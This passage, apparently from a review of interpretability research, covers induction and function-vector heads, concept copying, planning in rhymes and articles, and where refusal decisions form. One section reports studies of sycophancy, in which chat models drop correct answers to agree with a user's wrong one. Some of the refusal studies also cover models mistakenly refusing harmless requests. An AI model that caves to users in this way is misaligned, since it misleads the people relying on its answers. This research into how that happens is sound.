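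Of the other two models, one started with four layers and grew by duplicating them during training, and the other passed its input through the same eight layers twice. Both relied on induction heads more than the ordinary model did, for few-shot tasks as well as for late tokens. In all three models, function-vector heads still mattered more than induction heads for few-shot accuracy. The balance between copying and transformation therefore depends partly on a model's design and training, and results from ordinary transformers may not carry over to other designs.

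### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt used Pythia's published training snapshots to follow individual heads over time. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

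Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction is a simple mechanism that makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with another function, and their induction scores fall because their attention has to serve both. The second conjecture is hard to reconcile with the ablations, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot. But the first doesn't explain why some function-vector heads never had high induction scores during training.

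Yin and Steinhardt suggest testing the first conjecture by removing induction heads during training. Şahin and colleagues ran a similar test with their model trained without signal from copyable tokens. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 for induction, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Function-vector heads formed anyway, and the model still needed them for tasks whose answers were not in the prompt. It also began to learn these tasks at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. This counts against the first conjecture, at least if the conjecture requires strong induction as the stepping stone.

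### High induction scores without reliance

A head with a high induction score attends to the token that a copying head would copy, but may not copy it. Of the ten heads with the highest induction scores in Şahin's modified model, six lowered that token's score instead of raising it.

Even real copying may be unimportant to a model. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz (2025) tried to strengthen induction by changing the training data. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, some on natural text alone and others on natural text mixed with snippets. In one version, each snippet was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, each natural example had a 50% chance of coming with a snippet, and this chance fell steadily to zero. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of compute, so the snippets replaced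 some of the natural text.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. For comparison, they separately removed the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table gives the relative change in average accuracy on 19 of the few-shot tasks that Todd and colleagues assembled.

| Model size | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With snippets: induction heads removed | With snippets: random heads removed |
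|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13B | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5B | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1B | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At the two smaller sizes, the snippets made induction heads appear two or three layers earlier, yet removing the top ones did less harm than in the models trained on natural text. At 1 billion parameters, however, the model trained on natural text had the stronger induction heads, and removing the top ones did it more harm. It also did best on the few-shot tasks.

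Sabry and Belz suggest that the snippets produced redundant induction heads, some of which could take over when others were missing. If so, the smaller drops show less reliance on particular heads but provide little evidence about reliance on copying in general. The figures for the smallest model are also noisy, since they show a 17% improvement from removing random heads, which is unlikely to be a real effect. The table does not contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter for such tasks, because Sabry and Belz removed induction heads even if they also had high function-vector scores.

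### Copying tokens and copying meanings

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) divide copying into two kinds. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the tokenizer splits it into several tokens.

To find concept heads, they used words such as "waxwing", which consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". The procedure has three steps:

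1. Run the model on a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again and "w". The model can now copy "ax" from earlier in the prompt.
2. Replace everything in the first half with other random tokens, which leaves nothing to copy.
3. In this second run, restore one head's output from the first run at the token just before the final "w", and measure how much the probability of "ax" rises one step later.

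A head that copied only the next token would help with "w". If it also helps with "ax", it is probably carrying the whole word. For a set of words $\mathcal{C}$, where $c_2$ is a word's second token, the score of head $h$ is

$$\text{ConceptCopying}(h)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\Bigl(P(c_2\mid h\text{ restored})-P(c_2\mid h\text{ not restored})\Bigr).$$

The token-copying score uses random tokens in place of the word and measures the probability of the next token. Few heads scored near the top for both token copying and concept copying. When Llama 2 7B was about to copy "windowpane", its token heads attended to the first piece, "window", and its concept heads attended to the last piece, "ane".

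#### A double dissociation

Feucht and colleagues then gave models a list of ten words followed by a second list, which the model had to complete. The second list could be an exact copy, or it could contain translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama 2 7B, the two kinds of head turned out to support different tasks:

| Second list | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| The same random tokens | Copying fails | Little effect |
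| The same English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy drops |

Psychologists call this pattern, in which each removal destroys an ability that the other leaves intact, a double dissociation. It is stronger evidence than a single drop in accuracy, since weakening the whole model could not produce both results. The comparison is also fairer than Yin and Steinhardt's, because both scores measure causal effects on copying. The model can still copy English words after either removal because either route is enough.

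Llama 3 8B gave similar results. In OLMo 2 7B, removing concept heads also damaged the copying of random tokens. In Pythia 6.9B, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for the Pythia result, but they note that Pythia was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and the other models on at least 2 trillion. They suggest that its two kinds of head may therefore be partly fused. Seven of Yin and Steinhardt's twelve models were Pythia models, so their induction heads may also have been less specialised than those in models trained for longer.

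#### Paraphrase instead of copying

The effect is easiest to see when a model has to repeat a whole sentence. With 32 token heads removed, Llama 2 7B repeated "in many cases have caught myself" as "I have caught myself many times". Llama 3 8B, with the same number removed, replaced a four-line Python loop with a single line that did the same job. These models could still reproduce the meaning of a text without token copying.

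These are individual examples, and Feucht and colleagues chose to remove 32 heads because doing so produced paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether. Pythia 6.9B's paraphrase added a claim that was not in the original sentence, and only Llama 3 8B produced a correct version of the loop.

#### Meaning from one set of heads, language from another

Translation requires a meaning and a language to express it in. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the top 80 concept heads in Llama 2 7B from a prompt for translating the word for "child" from Spanish to Italian. They inserted these into a prompt for translating a different word from Japanese to Chinese, and the model wrote the Chinese word for "child". When they instead inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model still translated the German word, but into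 English.

The function-vector result did not hold for every pair of languages. Patching the function-vector heads from the Spanish-to-Italian prompt into the Japanese-to-Chinese one did not make the model write Italian. In both Llama models, the highest-scoring concept head is also the highest-scoring function-vector head, so the two groups overlap.

### An opinion that shares no words with the answer

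Models often give up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies how the user's opinion influences the answer in chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. It uses four-option science questions that a model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion but got wrong when the user named a wrong option. The results below are for Llama.

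The researchers replaced the output of one head at a time, at the last prompt position, with its output from the run without the user's opinion, to see which heads restored the correct answer. For comparison, they swapped the letters of two options in a prompt with no opinion, which changes the correct letter. Some heads in layer 17 and above mattered in both cases, so they probably retrieve whichever answer the model is about to give. In earlier layers, a small group of heads mattered only when the user had stated an opinion. Replacing the outputs of the top four opinion heads reduced agreement with the wrong answer from 100% to 13.5%.

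An induction head could produce this result by copying the letter that the user named. To rule that out, Chen and colleagues replaced the letter with a description that shared no content words with the option. For example, the user described the lightest and most abundant element instead of giving hydrogen's letter. Eight of the ten most important opinion heads stayed the same. On repeated random tokens, the original ten had copying scores at chance, and none met the criteria for an induction head.

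The opinion heads might still carry the answer itself in a form that the copying tests miss, so Chen and colleagues patched them between unrelated trivia questions. A head that carries "hydrogen" should make "hydrogen" more likely even in a prompt about something else. The later answer-fetching heads had this effect, but the opinion heads' effect was only about a fifth as large. Chen and colleagues conclude that opinion heads mostly carry a reference to the answer the user prefers, which later heads use to find that answer in the prompt.

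Literal copying cannot explain how a description of hydrogen leads the model to the right option. But the later heads may still copy that option's letter, much as GPT-2 small copies "Mary" after other heads have identified the name to avoid. The model also changed its answer when the user only asked whether it was sure, though that prompt contained no preferred answer to copy. A largely different set of heads mattered in that case, and several of them seemed to suppress the original answer.

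### Is moving a meaning still copying?

Defenders of the copying account can reply that concept heads copy too. These heads find the matching word earlier in the prompt and carry its meaning forward, which Feucht and colleagues describe as semantic copying. The translation experiment supports this reply, because the output still meant "child" and only the language was different.

Antonyms are a problem for the copying account. Removing concept heads hurts performance on antonyms, so the model evidently needs the meaning of the original word. But the correct answer means the opposite, and in these lists that opposite meaning is usually nowhere in the prompt, so some other step has to reverse the original meaning. "Copying" could be defined broadly enough to include that step, but the copying account would then predict nothing beyond what the transformation account already predicts.

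The transformation account needs copying as well. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) returns to the ABA word puzzles, in which the third word repeats the first. Without examples, Gemma 2 2B solved 1% of them, and adding a function vector for the rule raised this to 86%. When the researchers also removed nine retrieval heads, which fetch the chosen word, accuracy fell to 13%. The model still had the rule from the vector but could no longer fetch the correct word.

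For translation, the dispute is largely over whether to use the word "copying" or "transformation", since both sides can agree that some heads carry a meaning and others influence the language. However, the claim that models mainly copy tokens predicts that removing token heads would ruin translation, and removing them had little effect in both Llama models. These studies used worked examples, word lists and short factual questions, so it is still unknown how much an ordinary chat response depends on each kind of head.

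#### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The bakery prompt could show whether copying a meaning is enough to explain an answer that is not in the prompt. MLPs may add "United Kingdom" to the vector at "Leeds" before the model reaches the question. A concept head could then move the country from that vector, which would be a kind of copying. Or it could move the city, and later layers would compute the country, as in the transformation account.

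To tell these apart, researchers could save the concept heads' outputs from a run that asks which country the bakery is in, then insert them into a run that asks which language most people speak there. If the model answers "the United Kingdom", the heads were already carrying the answer to the first question, but if it answers "English", they were carrying the place, and the model applied the new question to it. The researchers would have to replace the outputs of every head that brings information from "Leeds", because any head they missed could supply the city again and produce "English" whatever the concept heads carried.

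None of these studies ran this test. It would also need to cover many ordinary requests, since a model might copy some facts in finished form and compute others later. Researchers could remove token, concept and function-vector heads in turn on the same requests, leaving in place any head that ranks high on more than one score, and record which words of the response become less likely. The copying account predicts that removing token and concept heads will reduce the words' probability most, even for words that are not in the prompt. The transformation account predicts that removing function-vector heads will have the largest effect on words that are not in the prompt.

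## Is an early decision used, or only readable?

Dong and colleagues could use the prompt's activations to predict attributes of the response, such as the animal in a story. For the early-selection account to be correct, later words must also depend on that information. Several groups have since tested this by changing the activations, and the response changed for some attributes, though often only in a few models.

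### The animal in the story

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the prompts that led to one of the four most common animals, usually 600 or more per model, and trained probes to predict the animal from the activations at the last prompt token. For Llama 3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, the probes reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that weights the four animals equally, where 1 is perfect) of 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. The probes did almost as well on Qwen3 8B and 32B, and worse on the other Qwen3 models.

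Hanna and Ameisen then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal. They replaced the activations at the last token, in every layer at once, with those from the paired prompt, and let the model write. If that position had held the choice of animal, the model should have switched to the paired prompt's animal. It did so less than 10% of the time in every model they patched, and in most cases the animal did not change. Some of those switches may be chance, since there were only three other common animals to switch to.

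The test was set up to favor finding early selection, because replacing the whole vector carries over anything the probe could have been reading and also makes the model start its sentence with the first token of the other response. The most likely explanation for the failure is that the story makes some animals more probable, which a probe can detect, and the model selects an animal only when it reaches that word. The earlier words in the sentences also did little to narrow down the animal. One model wrote of "a small, curious fox", for example, but many other animals could be small and curious.

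Hanna and Ameisen caution that the patch worked better on Llama 3 8B, the only model they tested from the original study, than on the Qwen3 models. They add that the relevant information could be spread over several features that researchers would have to change together. The patch also covered only one position, so it would not have changed a choice that the model had stored earlier in the prompt, for example at the word "animal". Hanna and Ameisen tested only one of Dong's six attributes, so their result is not direct evidence about response length or the number of reasoning steps.

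### One word ahead: "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen's standard for planning has two parts. In forward planning, a representation causes the model to write a particular word later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that allow that word to follow. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may prevent it from writing "Austin" later. But a model can predict "is" without knowing the capital, so this would probably not count as backward planning.

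English articles provide a simple test of the backward condition. A sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", and the model can choose "an" reliably only if it already represents the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen tested this with 458 descriptions of jobs and objects, which Claude 4 Sonnet generated and they checked by hand. The correct article was "an" for 105 of them. All the Qwen3 models usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but only those with at least 14 billion parameters wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a". Lack of knowledge does not explain the failures, because on a similar task about how many animals were left, small models worked out the number correctly but wrote "there are 1 dog".

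Researchers using transcoders found features for the coming word, such as "accountant", at the last token of the prompt. These activated other features that promote "an". Setting the word features to zero made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five in cases it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, while boosting random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor boosting the word features had much effect where the answer was "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

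When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while holding all other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. This suggests that the word features raise the score of "an" mostly through other features, not directly. They also found similar features for "is" and "are" in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where it is less plausible that the model treats the phrase as one long word, as it might with "an accountant". A Spanish version with "el" and "la" mostly failed because the models had few features for the coming noun.

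These experiments show that a representation of a later word is used, but they do not favour early selection over the stepwise account. A model needs the noun to choose the article, so it would compute "accountant" before writing "an" even if it computed every token from scratch. It could then compute the noun again after writing "an". A longer gap between choosing the word and writing it makes a better test.

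### A rhyme stored at the line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "rabbit" at the end of a couplet's first line influenced a word seven words later. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for a similar effect in 14 open models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

The first test used linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. On ordinary text, a probe looking eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequencies. In couplets, the probes predicted the rhyming word far better than that, although it came about eight tokens after the line break. In the largest model of each family, the probes were clearly more accurate at the line break than at the first token of the second line. This difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the largest, but was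 indistinguishable from zero in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama 3 models.

For the patching test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first lines ended in "a sudden sense of fright" and "a sudden sense of fear". Both prompts included the first few words of the second line ("and hoped that"), so a patch at the line break could not affect the ending by changing those words. They replaced the activations at either the rhyme word or the line break with those from the other prompt, generated 20 endings per pair, and counted how many rhymed with the other prompt's word. The table gives the results of replacing the activations in all layers at once.

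| Model | Rhyme word replaced | Line break replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The other ten models also responded little or not at all at the line break, with rates of at most 7%. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B did not use the rhyme, although it was readable there. They went back to the rhyme word while writing the second line, as the stepwise account predicts. Ma and Rui suggest that the probes could still succeed because the line break may attend to the rhyme word and collect information about it that nothing reads later.

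In Gemma-3-27B, patching a single layer at the line break worked best at layer 33, with a rate of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.78). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, with rates from 0.40 to 0.90. Around layer 30, patching the rhyme word stopped having much effect and patching the line break started to, so the information seems to move from one position to the other. A separate test with steering vectors, which used far more prompts, found the same shift, with success rates of 0.85 to 0.95 at the line break.

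#### Five heads that move the rhyme

Ma and Rui traced the handoff to five attention heads, three in layer 28 and two in layer 30. At the line break, three of the five attend almost exclusively to the rhyme word. Replacing the output of any one head, or of the top three together, had no measurable effect, but replacing all five outputs redirected 46% of the rhymes. A stricter version that let through only what these heads read from the rhyme word redirected 57%, about 90% of the 63% obtained by replacing the entire vector. Replacing random sets of heads or the MLPs had no effect.

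The jump in the effect between three heads and five suggests that the heads can substitute for one another, so ablating them one at a time would have made each look unimportant. It is unclear why the effect shrank with more than ten heads.

Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma normally reads the rhyme from the line break or only when someone inserts a different rhyme there. Their layer-by-layer results suggest that it normally does. From about layer 30, replacing the rhyme word no longer changes the rhyme, so the model must be getting the rhyme from somewhere else.

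But a stored rhyme specifies less than a stored word. Ma and Rui counted any ending with the right sound, whereas the features in Haiku represented particular words. Gemma-3-27B may carry the sound "-ear" to the line break and choose "appear" only at the end. The model would then be selecting a constraint on the response early, which is close to the kind of indexing that the stepwise account allows.

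### Are the words before the rhyme written for it?

If a model has chosen its rhyme, the rest of the line should lead up to it. Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested this in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters (*What's the plan?*, 2026). They computed steering vectors by taking the difference between average activations on first lines with different rhymes, such as lines ending in "pain" and lines ending in "sick". They added each vector at a single token.

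Steering at the rhyme word changed the rhyme in all the models. This alone is weak evidence of an early choice, because steering would also change the rhyme in a model that used the rhyme word only when producing the rhyme. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. The two research groups therefore agree on Gemma 3 27B, and Maar and colleagues add Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from an earlier generation.

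To measure backward planning, the researchers deleted the last word of each couplet's second line and had the model complete that line without seeing the first. For example, they removed "trick" from "And stood for years, enduring every trick". If the wording leads up to the rhyme, the model should often choose a word with the same rhyming sound, even though it can no longer tell that the line comes from a poem. All 23 models did so more often than chance. Lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to the original one, so steering had changed more than the last word. For example, when Gemma 2 9B was steered towards "-ight", it replaced "where true joy will sing" with "bathed in a golden light".

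On this evidence, Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about Qwen3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the rhyme's sound and activated those for another sound. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for normal rhymes in the 14-billion-parameter model. The steering also changed the words before the rhyme, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely. With the steering still on, the models reached it just as often from the original wording.

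Hanna and Ameisen's attribution graphs suggest how these models rhyme without a plan. The rhyme has little influence on how a Qwen3 model starts the second line. Near the end, features that detect an approaching line ending make the model attend to the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. When Hanna and Ameisen activated these features early, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. Suppressing the features stopped most rhymes.

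The findings disagree less than they seem to. Maar's completion test can succeed even if a model prepares for the rhyme over only the last two or three words, because a line that ends "in the" makes "night" likely. In Gemma 2 9B, the two attention heads that carry most of the steering effect attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually influence the output only near the end of that line. Hanna and Ameisen also found some features for a specific word, such as "night", that became active shortly before phrases like "in the night". Their own test may be too strict, because strong steering could produce the new rhyme whatever the wording. Open models provide good evidence of preparation over a few words, but not over a whole line.

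Maar and colleagues also steered answers to questions towards nouns that needed a different article, and all 23 models then used that article more often. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models always wrote "a", but the two results are compatible because steering can make a model more likely to write the right article even if the model can't choose it unaided.

### A stricter definition, applied to code

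Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turned similar ideas into a procedure that researchers can run on any response. A feature counts as planning for a later word if it meets two criteria:

- **Future-token encoding.** When researchers multiply the feature's direction by the model's final matrix, the later word is among the highest-scoring tokens.
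- **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later word, and removes the later word from the response.

A case counts as undecided if the later word already appears in the prompt or if suppressing the feature makes the model write nonsense. It counts as improvisation if the feature affects the word only just before the model writes it.

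Haiku had completed the line about the carrot with "rabbit". Given the same line, Gemma 2 2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both criteria. Features for "habit" mattered only at the final step, where they combined cues about sound with cues about compulsion from "had to grab".

On short programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within one program. One task was to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote its first line of code. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model started a different program, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests.

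Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute the $n$th tetrahedral number, and the procedure traced a plan for the "2" in the factor $(n+2)$ back to the first layer at the word "find". If the task had the usual wording, "find the nth tetrahedral number", the model had not yet read which number to find at that point. The criteria may be too easy to meet, because any suppression that leads to a different sentence or program that still works is likely to remove the later word. Lindsey and colleagues instead introduced a chosen word, "green", which is less likely to happen by accident.

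Gemma 2 2B improvised its couplet, but this is not evidence against the finding that Haiku planned its own. Models can be expected to differ, and Haiku is probably far larger than Gemma 2 2B.

### Judging a request and refusing it

Whether to refuse is the most natural candidate for an early decision, and researchers have found where several models represent it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared two positions in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2: the last token of the user's instruction, and the last token of the whole prompt, which is part of the chat template. The informative cases were those where the model mistakenly refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one.

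In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, activations at the last token of the instruction grouped requests by whether they were harmful, regardless of whether the model refused them. At the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, activations grouped requests by whether the model refused. A harmless request that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second. The paper also examined neighbouring tokens, but only the last token of the instruction showed the harmfulness pattern in all three models.

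The model may have misjudged those requests by the end of the prompt, in which case both positions would represent harmfulness. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm and telling the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judged the request harmful should answer "Certainly", a word that normally opens a helpful reply. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, steering along either direction made models refuse, so the experiment distinguishes two causes of refusal that can't be told apart from refusals alone.

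How separate the harmfulness and refusal directions look depends on where researchers measure them. *HARC* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B they were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones. Reblitz-Richardson's *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a starker example from GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. The cosine between the two directions (1 if parallel, 0 if perpendicular) was 0.98 when both came from the end of the instruction, where overlapping sets of prompts define them, and 0.16 when the refusal direction came from a later position. The steering results are better evidence of a difference than these angles.

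Reblitz-Richardson also tested what information the decision depends on by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests in OLMo 3 7B. Swapping the part that represents moral content reproduced 66% of a full swap's effect on the model's moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. Refusal seemed to depend mainly on a narrower signal of harm. The sample was too small to establish the difference firmly, and Llama 3.1 8B appeared to use moral content more broadly.

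In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to commit to refusing in earlier layers than OLMo did. Neither model had written a word yet, so the comparison does not help decide between early selection and stepwise production.

None of this yet shows the kind of stored choice that the early-selection account needs, because under any account the last prompt position must determine how the reply opens. Zhao and colleagues and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether the rest of the reply changes when the opening words stay fixed, which Ma and Rui did test with couplets.

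### Knowing that a question has no answer

Similarly, a model may judge a question unanswerable and still not abstain. In the ten open models that Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied, the contributions of individual components identified unanswerable questions better than the models' own choices did. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe at the last prompt position separates answerable from unanswerable questions almost perfectly, yet the model abstains on only about a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

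Part of this gap may arise because many of the test questions are hypothetical or about the future, which makes them unanswerable, and a probe can learn to recognise that kind of wording. The model may represent that a question is speculative without representing that it should decline to answer. Even so, its activations contain enough information for a better decision than the one it makes. A probe for answerability is therefore a poor guide to what the model has decided, and researchers who want to study the decision need to label prompts by the model's response.

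### When reasoning models commit

A reasoning model can put off its decision until it has written several paragraphs. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, had four open models respond to 1,946 requests, some harmful and some borderline. For each request they generated five reasoning traces, and for each trace five final answers. They scored how far each answer complied, from 0 to 1. Let $\mathbf{s}_i$ be all the scores for request $i$, and $\mathbf{s}_{ij}$ the scores that followed trace $j$. They compared the average standard deviations

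$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma[\mathbf{s}_i]\bigr]\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbb{E}\bigl[\sigma[\mathbf{s}_{ij}]\bigr].$$

If one trace always led to refusal and another always to compliance, the spread over all answers would be 0.5 and the spread within each trace would be 0. Fixing the trace reduced the spread substantially in all four models. For GPT-OSS-20B, it fell to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the reasoning was complete.

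Every run on the same request starts from the same prompt activations, so if some runs end in refusal and others do not, the difference must come from the sampled tokens. This is a strong argument against a purely early decision, at least on requests where the outcome varies. Many other requests led to refusal every time. On those, the model could have decided before reasoning or reached the same conclusion in every trace, and the method cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

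Yamaguchi and colleagues tested when the outcome became fixed by cutting traces off after each sentence and having the model finish each truncated trace ten times. They used 32 requests per model, chosen because the outcome depended heavily on the trace. The first sentence often settled the outcome in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, while the outcome became fixed more gradually in GPT-OSS-20B. The Llama-based model learned its reasoning by imitating a larger model's output, whereas GPT-OSS was explicitly trained to reason about safety policies, which may explain the difference.

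Reblitz-Richardson's results for GPT-OSS fit this pattern. The model refused benign requests in all seven cases tested when its reasoning began with an analysis that found the request harmful. The prompt had therefore not fixed the decision, though seven cases is a very small sample.

These findings are compatible with those of Esakkiraja and colleagues, whose probes could usually predict a tool call before the model began reasoning. A probe can be accurate across many requests if most have a predictable outcome, even when the reasoning decides the rest.

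#### Early sub-answers in arithmetic

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024), in *Think-to-Talk or Talk-to-Think?*, ran a particularly clear test of whether an early result is used. Their models solved problems such as "A=1+B, B=2+3, A=?" by writing out the steps. The models had worked examples in the prompt but were not trained to reason. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe could read the value of B with 99.7% accuracy before the model wrote anything. For A, which takes two steps, the probe's accuracy was only 54.7% before the written steps began and 100% during them. Models from the Yi, Llama and Mistral families gave broadly similar results.

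Some of the early results were not needed for the answer. When a problem included an extra, irrelevant equation, the probe could still read the value of that equation's variable with 99.1% accuracy.

For the causal test, the researchers replaced the activations that held B with those from a problem where B had a different value. Across 2,000 problems, Qwen2.5-7B always changed its final answer to match. When they made the same replacement but forced the model to write the original steps, the final answer always followed those steps. The stored value of B therefore affected the answer only through the steps the model wrote.

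The first experiment alone would have looked like proof of a stored choice. Any study that changes an activation at the end of the prompt and then lets the model write freely has the same problem.

### Which early choices have causal support

The table compares the attributes by what happens when researchers change the early activation.

| Attribute | Effect of the change | Models |
|---|---|---|
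| A particular rhyming word | Changes the last word even when the words before it stay the same, and can change those words too | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| The sound of a rhyme, at the line break | Changes the rhyme, even with the opening words fixed in Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 9B |
| A noun that needs "a" or "an" | Changes the article before it | Qwen3 from 4 billion parameters; under steering, all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested |
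| The animal in a story | Rarely brings in the other prompt's animal | Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 |
| A sub-answer in arithmetic | Changes the final answer only through the written steps | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Refusing or abstaining | Changes whether the model declines, but the studies did not isolate its effect on later words | Several open models and Claude 3.5 Haiku |

Only the two kinds of rhyme meet the early-selection account's own standard, and only in three models. Size alone does not explain which ones, since Gemma 2 9B stores the rhyme's sound at the line break and the larger Llama 3.1 70B does not. For refusing and abstaining, there is good evidence that a model has represented its choice by the end of the prompt, though reasoning models may decide later. Even so, this choice may directly affect only the first few words, and the rest of the reply may follow from those words.

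## Prompt or memory: what decides where an answer comes from

Suppose a prompt reads "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple" from its weights. "Apple" doesn't appear in the prompt, so the next word shows which source the model used.

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used this prompt in *Competition of Mechanisms* to study how copying and parametric recall compete. They summarise two earlier findings about recall. Meng and colleagues traced facts in GPT-2 to MLPs in the middle layers, and Geva and colleagues then described two steps. First, MLPs in early layers add related information to the vectors at the subject's tokens, here "iPhone". Attention heads in later layers then select the requested fact and carry it to the last position. Recall therefore also depends on heads that read from earlier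 positions, but these heads read information that MLPs added there rather than the user's own words.

### Copying beats recall in GPT-2

Ortu and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts of this kind, and the false answer scored higher than the true one in 96% of them. They then applied the logit lens at every layer and position. In early layers, the score for the true answer was highest at the subject ("iPhone"), and the score for the false answer was highest where that answer appeared in the prompt ("Google"). At the last position, both scores grew from layer to layer, and the false answer's score was higher after the fifth layer. Attention contributed more to this difference than the MLPs did.

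The most active heads all attended to "Google", even those that favoured "Apple". The heads that favoured "Apple" did so by lowering the score of the false answer, "Google", rather than raising the score of "Apple". One of them was head 7 in layer 10, which McDougall and colleagues had already identified as a copy-suppression head. When Ortu and colleagues multiplied by five the attention from this head and one other to the false answer, the share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%.

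### Two re-examinations

Two groups at the University of Amsterdam re-examined these results in 2025. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that each model could recall when the prompt contained no false statement. But Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that the true answer was GPT-2 small's top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts selected for it. For the rest, copying faced little competition from recall. After filtering the prompts properly, they still reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 small and Pythia 6.9B.

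The form of the prompt strongly affected the answers. In the original prompts, the model has to finish a sentence that it has just read in full, which is ideal for an induction head. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the second sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), and GPT-2 small's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50%. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, kept the statement form but varied the wording. When the first sentence became "Consider iPhone. It was developed by Google." and the second stayed the same, true answers rose from 4% to 22%. When both sentences had the "Consider" form, so that the model could again repeat the first one word for word, true answers fell to 0.5%. Much of the 96% was therefore due to verbatim repetition.

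Some of the apparent recall was also copying. Many of the prompts asked which company made a product whose name contained the true answer, such as the Honda Aviator or Microsoft Office 2007. Campregher and colleagues counted such hints in 62% of GPT-2's prompts and 29% of Pythia's. They then increased the two heads' attention to the false answer tenfold. GPT-2 gave the true answer 71% of the time when the subject contained it and only 23% of the time when it did not. In 45% of the prompts without a hint, it gave neither answer. This suggests that when GPT-2 was kept from copying the false answer, it often copied the true one from the subject instead. In Pythia, the same kind of change raised true answers from about 30% to about 40% on prompts without a hint.

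#### False copies or all copies?

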